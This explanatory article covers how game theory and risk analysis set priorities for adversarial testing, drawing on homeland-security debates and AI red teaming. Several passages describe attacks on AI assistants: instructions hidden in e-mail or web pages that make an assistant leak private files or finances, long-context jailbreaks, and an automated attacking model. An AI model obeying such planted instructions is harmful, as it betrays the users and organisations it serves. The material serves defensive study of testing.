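# How game-theoretic models of attackers and defenders set priorities in adversarial testing

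## Adversarial testing and the problem of a limited budget

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, by hand or with software, to find its weaknesses before real attackers use them. Armies and computer security teams have long done this, and most large developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too. No team has time to try every attack, so testers have to choose which ones to try. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to do this. Testers predict which attacks an adversary would pick, then test where testing would reduce the expected harm most.

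Adversarial testing is also called red teaming, a name that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security to attack classified systems and report what they found. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

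According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include adversarial testing in their published safety policies, but their practices vary widely and few standards exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains Inspect, a software framework that testers use to build their own evaluations. Programs now carry out some of the attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that writes an attack, sends it to a target model and then tries again.

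### Threat models

Before testing anything, a team writes down a threat model, which CSET defines as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. CSET gives two examples. In the first, a company's AI assistant can read and send e-mail and has access to private data. An outsider hides instructions in a message, the assistant follows them, and the company's finances end up in the wrong hands. In the second, users of a chatbot with some knowledge of law rely on its false advice and get fined in court. Models of attackers and defenders help much more with the first example than with the second, because the second has no attacker.

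The threat model determines what a test can find. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives them lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone persuading a clerk to open the door gives them personnel files. A team that spends its week on the locks learns almost nothing about the clerks, and the bank may then think it is safer than it is.

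### Why nobody can test everything

Software testers have long assumed that they cannot test everything. One of the seven principles in ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level*, from the syllabus for a basic testing certificate, is that no one can try all combinations of inputs and starting conditions except in trivial cases, so testers should use risk analysis and priorities to focus their effort.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten pieces, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Most of those prompts are gibberish or near-copies of one another, so the number overstates the difficulty of testing. But Majumdar and Chavan (2026) point out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that the same instruction can be harmless or dangerous depending on the earlier conversation, the documents the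 system has retrieved and the tools it may use. New capabilities also make new attacks possible. Once models could accept very long inputs, attackers could fill those inputs with examples that steer a model towards behaviour its safeguards should prevent.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem (no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement) to argue for limits on how robust an AI system's guardrails can be. Majumdar and Chavan read the result as applying to fixed guardrails, and reply that real defenders keep updating theirs. Under their assumptions, defenders eventually fix the weakness behind each attack. But if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, some attack can still work at every moment, and neither result helps a team that must release its system next month.

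Testing for even one kind of attack has no obvious point at which to stop. In the *GPT-Red* experiments, an attacking model that could build on its earlier attempts against a GPT-5-series model succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when many attempts were allowed. A system's apparent weakness depends partly on how many attempts the tester's budget allows.

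### Attacker, defender and a two-option game

A game-theoretic model has players, choices and payoffs. In adversarial testing, the players are an attacker and a defender who tests and repairs the system. A payoff is what a player expects to gain from a choice, minus what the player spends on it. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant worries about two attacks. In one, a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out confidential files, which is worth 6 to the attacker. In the other, a forged invoice gets the assistant to approve a payment, which is worth 3. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that attacks use no resources and that the company loses whatever the attacker gains. Before each release, the testing team has time to deal with only one attack, and its repair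 blocks that attack completely for that release.

| Team's plan for each release | Attacker's expected gain from file theft | Attacker's expected gain from forged invoice | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover file theft | 0 | 3 | Forged invoice |
| Always cover the invoice | 6 | 0 | File theft |
| Draw lots: file theft with probability 2/3, invoice with probability 1/3 | 2 | 2 | Either |

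The best fixed plan covers file theft and loses 3. Choosing at random which attack to cover, which game theorists call a mixed or randomised strategy, can reduce the expected loss. If $p$ is the probability of covering file theft, the attacker expects $6(1-p)$ from stealing files and $3p$ from the invoice. Both equal 2 at $p = 2/3$, and any other probability makes one of the attacks worth more than 2.

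Commitment means fixing a plan first and sticking to it, knowing that the other side may discover it. In this example the company could publish its odds and still lose only 2. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, committing first can improve a side's result. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a small game in which a leader who moves at the same time as the follower gets 2. A leader who first commits to choosing each of two actions half the time gets 3.5, because the follower's best response changes.

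The lottery works only if the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome. That is plausible at an airport, where a plotter can watch the checkpoints for weeks without learning tomorrow's roster. But someone attacking an AI assistant can often try both attacks and keep whichever works. Against such an attacker, the company using the lottery loses 4 on average (3 in two releases out of three, 6 in the remaining one), which is worse than always covering file theft. The team can instead split its time within each release. If two-thirds of the time cuts the chance of file theft by two-thirds, and the remaining third cuts the chance of invoice fraud by one-third, a single attempt at either is again worth 2, and there is no secret draw to uncover. An attack's coverage is the share by which testing and repair cut its chance of success. The team would have to measure whether a third of the time gives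 a third of the protection.

### Ranking by likelihood and severity

Most organisations set priorities more simply. They estimate each bad event's expected loss, which is its likelihood multiplied by the harm it would do, and start with the largest. Security agencies usually split likelihood into threat (the chance that someone attacks) and vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds), then multiply both by consequence (the harm done). The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, found that the literature centres on these three factors.

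The formula comes from work on natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flood risk on the Thames. It works well for a river town because records show how often the water reaches a given height, engineers can estimate whether the levee will hold, and surveys of buildings can be used to estimate the damage. The committee judged the department's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art, but it judged the same multiplication to be "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

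What differs is that a storm's probability does not depend on the sea wall, whereas an attack's probability depends on the defence. (Floods are not entirely free of feedback. The committee notes that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a flood does come. But the wall does not summon the storm.)

If four out of five past attackers of the e-mail assistant went for the files, file theft scores 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the forged invoice scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The team therefore puts all its time into file theft and expects a remaining loss of 0.6. But an attacker who responds to the defence switches to invoices, and the company loses 3, five times the estimate. The estimate was too low because the record of past attacks, though accurate, showed only what attackers did against the old defence.

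Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how a defender should divide a limited resource among sites when the effect of spending is proportional to the amount spent. If the threat is random, the best plan concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most impact, but if the threat is an adversary, the best plan spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites.

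A ranking of likely attacks can become wrong once the attacker learns it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, so their probability falls to zero. He also avoids the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and picks the one in the middle.

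Secrecy does not fully solve this, since attackers also do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. A defender who looks only at these odds would expect the attacker to choose B, and so would guard B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 0.4 probability that he learns it would not and turns to A. Guarding B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding both lightly saves 576,000.

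Likelihood and severity are still useful. The National Research Council's committee kept the three factors as a way to break risk into parts, but objected to multiplying them as if they were independent. In one version of Brown and Cox's example, the attacker's research is too weak to change his mind, and the simple forecast leads to the right decision. The game-theoretic objection applies to the extent that attackers adapt, so planners can treat attackers who repeat last year's method out of habit much as they treat weather.

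### Defending and evaluating

Discussions of priorities often merge the decision about what to defend with the decision about what to evaluate. Defending means spending to reduce an attack's chance of success or the harm it does, while evaluating means spending to find out how large that chance or harm is. A police dog at an airport terminal defends directly, because it may find a bomb. A tester who finds a fault in an AI assistant makes nobody safer unless someone repairs the fault, restricts the assistant or holds back the release.

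Majumdar and Chavan model three steps separately. Testing must continue to reach unrepaired weaknesses, someone must repair what the testers report, and later updates must preserve the repair. Each step can fail even if the others succeed. A team may correctly identify a fault but have no effective patch for it, and further training of a model can undo safety training that used to work.

The two decisions can also favour different attacks. If a team already knows that a weakness is serious and how to fix it, it should fix it rather than spend another week measuring it. Brown and Cox state the principle that information has no value unless it can change a decision, even when it makes predictions more accurate. Conversely, a team may think, without much evidence, that an attack would fail, though it would be disastrous if it succeeded. There may be nothing to repair yet, but a test could change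 the decision to release, so evaluation may be very valuable. Some laws and company policies also call for evaluation regardless of where the danger ranks.

### From duopolies to AI models

The idea of a player who commits first comes from economics. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output and a second firm sees this before setting its own. The leader does best by working out the follower's best response in advance. Security researchers later treated the defender as the leader. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomise their road checkpoints since August 2007. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists later systems for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, in use since 2009, and for Coast Guard patrols, and also names software testing as an application.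 *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such games to assign scarce reviewers to AI evaluations. Majumdar and Chavan published their model of discovery and repair in October 2026.

The evidence from the airport is encouraging but limited. Pita and colleagues report very positive feedback from the police after a six-month trial, but that does not show that fewer attacks occurred. Their claim to make the best use of a fixed number of officers assumes that the payoffs in the model are accurate. Milind Tambe co-wrote the airport paper, the 2018 survey and the 2026 proposal, so these are not three independent endorsements. For AI evaluation, Kim and colleagues offer a research agenda, and they list estimating payoffs among the unsolved problems.

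Their example illustrates the practical difficulty of deciding how to use the next day of testing. A model that writes code may fail often but do little harm each time, while a model that gives medical advice may fail rarely but do far more harm each time. There are too few reviewers to test both properly, and an adversary may be watching for whatever they neglect.

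## How the model predicts which attack is chosen

To guess what an adversary will do with a weakness that testers neglected, a defender needs some account of how he chooses. The usual one gives each attack a payoff:

$$U = p\,g - c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds, $g$ is what the attacker gains if it does, and $c$ is the cost of the attempt, including money, working hours, computing power and the risk of arrest. Not attacking has no cost or gain, so its payoff is 0.

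Suppose the developer of an AI assistant that can read web pages and e-mail and operate other software is worried about three attacks. In attack A, data theft, a criminal plants instructions in a web page that make the assistant send him private files. In attack B, he gets the assistant to mass-produce text for scams. In attack C, he steals the model itself from the developer's computers. The numbers in this example are invented, and the unit could be thousands of dollars.

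| Option | Chance of success | Gain | Cost | Payoff | Payoff after a repair that halves A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data theft | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B: scam text | 0.8 | 6 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| C: theft of the model | 0.2 | 40 | 20 | −12 | −12 |
| No attack | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's best response is data theft, even though scam text has the highest chance of success and stealing the model offers the largest gain. He does not try to steal the model because he would have to spend 20 for an expected return of 8.

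Suppose the developer trains the assistant to ignore many planted instructions, which halves the success rate of data theft to 0.3. The payoff of data theft falls to 2, and the attacker switches to scam text. Switching to another attack after the first has become harder is called substitution. The repair lowers the payoff of data theft by 3 but the attacker's expected payoff by only 0.7. A much weaker repair would also have made the attacker switch, since scam text becomes the better choice once data theft succeeds less than 53% of the time.

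An attacker is deterred when every attack costs more than its expected gain. To achieve this here, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of data theft to below 10% and that of scam text to below about 8%. Stealing the model already costs the attacker more than the expected gain.

Strictly, $p$ is the attacker's own estimate. If he hasn't heard about the repair, he keeps trying data theft and fails more often. He also can't choose to exploit a weakness he hasn't discovered, however much he would gain from it.

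### Attackers who sometimes choose badly

The gap between 5 and 4.3 is small, and it is hard to believe that every attacker would notice it. People misjudge odds, copy each other and stick to what they know. Quantal response is a model of a chooser who takes better options more often but not always. The probability of option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options, including not attacking. With $\lambda = 1$, data theft has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148, scam text has about 74 and not attacking has 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives data theft about 67% of the choices and scam text about 33%. Theft of the model gets about three in a hundred million. After the repair, the weight of data theft drops to about 7, and the shares become 9% for data theft and 90% for scam text, with about 1% for not attacking.

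The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly differences in payoff affect the choice. At $\lambda = 0$, each of the four options gets 25%, even theft of the model. As $\lambda$ grows, the share of the best response approaches 100%. The ratio between the shares of two options is $e^{\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their payoffs. Before the repair, the payoff of data theft is 0.7 higher than that of scam text, so data theft is twice as common at $\lambda = 1$ and 33 times as common at $\lambda = 5$.

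Analysts usually estimate $\lambda$ from observed choices, and its value depends on the unit of payoff. An analyst who switches from thousands of dollars to dollars has to divide $\lambda$ by a thousand to keep the same forecast, so anyone using a value from another study has to check how that study measured payoffs.

The formula's predictions also depend on how finely the attacks are divided. Suppose the developer splits scam text into two entries, scam e-mails and scam phone messages, each with a payoff of 4.3. The predicted share of data theft then falls from 67% to 50%, although nothing about the attacker has changed. Analysts therefore need to group near-identical attacks before they apply the formula, and what counts as near-identical is a matter of judgement.

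Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, describe a 2010 model that used quantal response for the contest between an intruder inside an organisation and the software meant to detect him. They found that model more realistic than one with perfectly rational players, but hard to apply to other cases.

### Several kinds of attacker

So far we have assumed one attacker with known payoffs. But a fraudster and a foreign intelligence service want different things, and the developer may not know which will attack. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi proposed treating this as uncertainty about the opponent's type. Each type has its own payoffs and best response, and the developer assigns a probability to each type. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game.

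Suppose 90% of attackers are criminals with the payoffs in the table. The other 10% work for a state that values the stolen model at 150 instead of 40. For them, stealing the model has a payoff of 0.2 × 150 − 20 = 10, which is higher than their payoff from data theft. If each type chooses the attack with its highest payoff, the developer should expect data theft 90% of the time and model theft 10% of the time. Fixing the weakness that allows data theft would make the criminals switch to scam text, but the state's attackers would still try to steal the model.

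Averaging the payoffs first would give the wrong prediction. The average gain from a stolen model is 51, which gives a payoff of −9.8, so an attacker with that gain would never try to steal it. But no attacker has the average gain, and one in ten chooses to steal the model.

Harsanyi's standard solution makes the strong assumption that both sides start from the same probabilities over types and that each knows the other does. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, think this is unrealistic in security, where adversaries hide what they want and believe. They also object that game theory tends to lead to expensive protection, because it generally assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible, and many opponents are less ruthless and less calculating than that.

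### Simulating the attacker

Adversarial risk analysis, the approach that Banks and colleagues favour, solves only the defender's problem. The defender does not look for a pair of strategies that suits both sides. She forecasts the attacker's choice by solving his problem many times over with different guesses about him:

1. For one possible defence, draw the attacker's gains, costs and chances of success at random from the ranges she finds plausible.
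2. Find the attack with the highest payoff for that draw.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each attack comes out best. The shares are her forecast for that defence.
4. Do the same for every other defence, work out her expected loss under each forecast, and choose the defence with the smallest.

Suppose the developer in the example is sure of every number except the gain from data theft, which she thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 6 and 14. Data theft is the better choice for the attacker whenever that gain exceeds about 8.8, which has a 65% chance of being true. She therefore forecasts a 65% chance of data theft and a 35% chance of scam text, almost the same as the quantal response forecast of 67% and 33%.

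The two forecasts have different causes, however. Quantal response assumes that the attacker chooses erratically, while the simulation assumes that he always picks his best option but the developer doesn't know which one that is. After the repair, quantal response still gives data theft a 9% probability, but the simulation gives it zero, because even a gain of 14 now yields a payoff of only 3.2. Whether to keep watching for data theft therefore depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

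Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: chance in how an attack turns out, ignorance of the opponent's aims and resources, and ignorance of how he reasons. An analyst can handle the third kind by mixing several models of the opponent's reasoning instead of choosing one. In their example, the analyst assigns a probability of one third to each of three types of opponent: one who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who assumes the defender does not think strategically and responds accordingly.

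For an opponent who does not think strategically, they suggest forecasting from his past attacks. The analyst gives each attack a small starting count, adds the number of times he has used it, and divides by the total for all attacks. If the developer has seen six data thefts, two scams and no theft of the model, and starts each count at 1, the forecast is 7/11 for data theft, 3/11 for scams and 1/11 for theft of the model. If she gives half her weight to this forecast and half to a strategic attacker, whose best response to the repaired assistant is scam text, she should expect about 32% data theft, 64% scam text and 5% theft of the model.

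Banks and colleagues show that adversarial risk analysis and the Bayesian game recommend the same defence when the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice. The random draws in adversarial risk analysis correspond to Harsanyi's types. The two methods can recommend different defences when neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The first case usually better describes a developer whose released product anyone can probe. For her, the benefit of adversarial risk analysis is mostly practical, because it gives her a procedure for building the types instead of having to assume them.

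Adversarial risk analysis also requires fewer estimates than a Bayesian game. Joshi and colleagues count the probability distributions needed to forecast the other players when everyone chooses simultaneously. With five players, the Bayesian game requires twenty distributions and adversarial risk analysis requires four, because it makes forecasts from only one player's point of view.

Predicting the attacker's choice can still require too many calculations to be practical. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) considers two opponents who each divide their resources among several targets in steps of a tenth. Checking every combination takes over a million calculations for two targets, over 4 billion for three and about 10 quadrillion for five. El-Amine offers a faster approximate method, which found the right answer in a simplified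 test problem. An attacker who picks one item from a short list is far easier to simulate, but attackers often combine several methods against AI systems.

None of this gives the defender a source for her ranges. Banks and colleagues admit that the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part of the analysis to obtain.

### The dispute over fixed attack probabilities

A simpler method is to ask experts how likely each attack is and treat the answer as a fixed input. American risk analysts have argued for years over whether this is acceptable. A 2006 assessment prompted the debate. In it, the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 disease-causing agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would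 select a given target, select a given pathogen, acquire it, and so on. Analysts arranged these steps in an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch, then multiplied the result by the harm.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on it in that form. The committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, but it objected mainly to how the assessment treated terrorists' choices. It wrote that the probability that an intelligent adversary picks a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The experts had estimated the terrorists' choices separately from the harm those choices would do, as if terrorists didn't care about the result.

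The committee proposed three alternatives. The first keeps the event tree but assumes that terrorists choose the branch with the greatest expected damage at each of their decisions. The second has three stages: the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with what it has already bought. The third is a game-theoretic model with random consequences. The committee wanted such models in addition to event trees, so the department could still use probabilities for events that really are random, such as how far an infection spreads.

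Parnell and four colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because any event looks improbable once analysts divide it into enough steps, and a complete event tree adds all the branches up again. The real problem is that the attackers chose the target and the weapon together to serve one aim, so the two choices were not independent random events.

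Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticized multiplying the three factors, using a framework that the department applied to critical infrastructure. One of his objections was that the factors can be correlated. Suppose a weakness is open on half of all days, an attacker strikes on half of all days, and a successful attack does 100 units of harm. The formula gives an average harm of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 units a day. But the true average is 50 if the attacker strikes only when the weakness is open, and 0 if he strikes only when it is closed. A second weakness with the same averages and a harm of 120 scores 30, so it ranks above the first even if its attacker never finds it open. Cox recommended leader-and-follower models instead, with the defender as the leader.

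Ezell and colleagues published the best-known defence of expert probabilities in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and an earthquake. They also pointed out that intelligence agencies watch terrorists continually and are among the best sources on what terrorists intend. They said analysts should turn that knowledge into inputs and use them alongside other models.

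Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 article in reply. Besides the attacker who avoids whatever the experts rank highest, they describe one who has no idea what will work, so he attempts whatever the defender's analysis shows is most likely to succeed. Any forecast would then come true, and a random ranking would be just as accurate as the experts' ranking. Another attacker waits until his chance of success reaches some threshold. The more patient he is, the more often his attacks succeed, so the defender can't estimate vulnerability without knowing something about his patience.

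Their most instructive example uses a set of invented records. Here X and Y stand for their two kinds of attack.

| Attempts that succeeded | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y is easier than X for both kinds of attacker. X has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row concludes that X is four times as likely to succeed and strengthens her defences against it. If the elite attackers then move to Y, their success rate nearly doubles. However, Brown and Cox measure success, not harm, and the elite attackers presumably had a reason for passing up the easier option a thousand times. If X does far more damage, pushing them towards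 Y might still be worthwhile.

Brown and Cox propose replacing the single forecast with a set of forecasts, one for each thing the attacker might know. The table applies this to their earlier example of a 30% attack and a 60% attack. The attack probabilities are theirs, and the expected deaths follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Probability of the 30% attack | Probability of the 60% attack | Deaths if the defender guards only against the 60% attack | Deaths if she guards lightly against both |
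|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the 60% attack would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the plan with the least bad worst case, which is light protection against both. The drawback is that deaths double if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

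In this example, the defender is worse off against a fully informed attacker than against an uninformed one. Brown and Cox, however, describe the bottom row as the lowest risk to the defender, because a fully informed attacker sometimes sees that neither attack would work and stays away. The chance of an attempt falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attempt then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

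Ezell objected that toy examples do not show the alternative methods would work on a real terrorism problem. A single counterexample is still enough to refute a general claim that the formula guides spending well. But the objection is reasonable as a practical complaint, because the counterexamples do not show how often real rankings mislead, and El-Amine's calculation counts suggest that scale is a serious difficulty. The critics are also not a large and independent group. Gerald Brown sat on the committee, helped develop its three-stage model, signed the 2008 commentary and co-wrote the 2011 article. David Banks signed the commentary and later led the overview of adversarial risk analysis.

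The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender may put probabilities on an enemy's choices. Adversarial risk analysis does this, and the 2008 committee itself held that probability theory was adequate for expressing uncertainty. The critics are right that the same probabilities cannot be used for every defence, and the assistant example shows how large the error from doing so can be. Under quantal response with $\lambda = 1$, attackers gain about 5.6 on average before the repair, ignoring their costs. An analyst who keeps the old shares of 67% and 33% expects the repair to cut this to 3.6. Once the attackers have shifted to scam text, they still gain 4.6, so the repair achieves only half the reduction she expected. An expert could have avoided this mistake without game theory by making a new estimate for the repaired assistant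 and considering which attacks the attackers would switch to.

The critics' models still rely on expert judgement. Brown and Cox cite research in which expert forecasts of political conflict did slightly worse than random guesses, but someone has to estimate the attacker's gains, costs and chances of success, and the people available are often the same experts. They are asked different questions, though, such as what a stolen model is worth to a rival state. The answer to that question at least stays roughly the same when the developer repairs something else.

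### Mistakes about what the attacker wants

If those answers are wrong, the forecast can give a near-zero probability to an attack that is almost certain. Suppose the developer assumes that all attackers are criminals who value a stolen model at 40, but the next attacker values it at 150. Her forecast puts the probability of model theft at three in a hundred million. With the correct gain and the same $\lambda$, the same formula gives 99%. Model theft becomes more likely than data theft once the gain exceeds 125. The developer's own loss does not enter the calculation, so the forecast would be just as low even if the theft would ruin her.

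In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report, the National Academies' 2008 committee assumed that terrorists want to maximise the damage the government wants to minimise, citing a captured al-Qaeda manual. It argued that if a terrorist has some other aim, the defender's result only improves. This is nearly right for the committee's own three-stage model, which picks the defence whose worst attack does the least damage. An attacker with another aim can't do more damage than that worst attack.

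However, the guarantee covers only the attacks on the analyst's list and only the kind of damage she measured. A government that counts deaths, for example, gets no assurance about an attacker who wants to ruin farmers. The guarantee also does not cover a defence built around one predicted attacker, such as the developer's plan to deal with data theft and scam text because criminals prefer them. The developer could protect herself by preparing for the worst attack on her list, but then she would have to spend on preventing theft of the model even if nobody who can steal it wants to.

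To find overlooked aims, the committee suggested red teaming, in which people play terrorists after immersing themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. The National Academies chapter calls this a relatively inexpensive way for decision makers to learn what they have missed about their opponents, and recommends it as a check on the scenarios a model ranks highest. It adds that such exercises reveal vulnerabilities but do not directly settle how to divide money among defences. A role player can tell the developer that a stolen model might be worth 150 to some attacker, but the developer still has to decide how likely that attacker is.

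## What attackers have been observed to choose

The examples so far used invented payoffs for the attackers. Researchers have also compared these models with real choices made by poachers, hijackers, people who break into computers, and paid players in online games.

### Guards and gates

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) compared perfect rationality with quantal response. They built an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, in which players choose one of eight gates to break into. Players know that three gates are guarded, but not which three. For each gate, the screen shows the chance of meeting a guard, the points won if there is none and the points lost if there is one. At a gate with a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, the expected score is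 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points.

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 50 cents plus a cent per point. Between 80 and 91 people played each game. The researchers tried ten defences on each of seven sets of payoffs. One defence assumed that attackers always choose the gate with the highest expected gain. Others assumed quantal response, and these did significantly better than the first in six of the seven sets.

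Both models predicted individual choices poorly. The gate each model rated most likely was wrong for 67% of players, compared with 87.5% for a random guess. Quantal response was much better than perfect rationality at predicting how a whole group would spread across the gates, which is mostly what a defender who faces many attackers needs to know. On a measure where 0 means a perfect match, its forecasts were about 0.23 away from the players' actual choices, against 0.76 for perfect rationality.

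The rarer choices could cause the defender large losses. At one gate, the attacker could gain only 1 point and could lose 10. Two of the other defences treated gates that looked clearly worse than the attacker's best option as unlikely targets, so they guarded this one no more than 5% of the time. About 10% of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points when it was unguarded.

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that prepares for the attack that would hurt the defender most, much as the 2008 bioterrorism committee proposed. It generally had the best worst-case result of the ten defences. But on average it did worse than the quantal-response defences in all seven sets, because it did not use the players' preferences.

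A follow-up with 80 players and four new sets of payoffs found a weakness in plain quantal response. Players were drawn to the least guarded gate more strongly than its expected gain could explain. In two of the sets, the defender would lose at least 6 points from a break-in at that gate, and more than 10% of players chose it. When the researchers used a defence that allowed for this attraction and guarded the gate more heavily, no players chose it.

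### Is it worth modelling the attacker at all?

Soon afterwards, a defence with no model of human choice outperformed plain quantal response in a comparison over more than 100 sets of payoffs. This defence only limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker strays from his best option. The researchers had not tuned it, though they had tuned quantal response on plenty of data.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the trouble lay in the expected gain and not in the random element. They kept the formula for the shares but replaced the payoff with a weighted sum:

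$$\hat U = -9.85\,x + 0.37\,R + 0.15\,P$$

Here $x$ is the chance of a guard, $R$ is the reward and $P$ is the penalty, written as a negative number. In this formula, people add up what they like and dislike about a gate, rather than multiplying the reward by the chance of getting it as a calculating attacker would. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters them about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

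Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 players and then tested them on 100 other sets of payoffs. The predicted choices were statistically compatible with the players' actual choices in 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's own gains and losses to the sum lowered the figure to 44%.

They then tested the defence based on this formula against its rivals in new games. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows in how many of the 22 sets of payoffs the new defence did significantly better or worse.

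| Players and game | Rival defence | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | No model of human choice | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | No model of human choice | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | No model of human choice | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | No model of human choice | 11 | 10 | 1 |

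The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their choices were only slightly closer to those of the theory's calculating attacker than the online workers' choices were. The value of $\lambda$ that best fitted the experts' choices was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the workers. If one gate was worth a point more than another, experts chose it about 2.5 times as often as the other, and workers chose it about 2.2 times as often.

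As the last two rows of the table show, the defence in the larger game improved once the researchers had estimated new weights from 388 choices. The factors kept the same order of importance, but the weight on the chance of a guard went from −9.85 to −15.29. If the weights change that much between a game with eight gates and one with 24, a developer has little reason to expect them to describe criminals probing an AI assistant.

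The win counts probably also exaggerate how much the choice of model usually matters, because Nguyen and colleagues chose payoffs that made the competing defences differ a lot. The games left out much of what real attackers face. Players saw the exact odds, risked a few cents and could not decline to attack. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, players did not learn whether they had succeeded until the end, so they could not adapt. Milind Tambe, who worked on the airport system, co-wrote both papers. The games do establish fairly well that even trained people spread their choices over several options, including some bad ones.

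### Poachers and the places nobody patrols

Wildlife rangers have tested predictions about poachers in the field. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which forecasts where poachers will set snares and then plans patrols. An early version scored each area with a weighted sum of its features, much like the formula for the gates. But on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, decision trees, which sort areas by a series of simple questions, predicted poaching better than a more elaborate model of poachers' behaviour.

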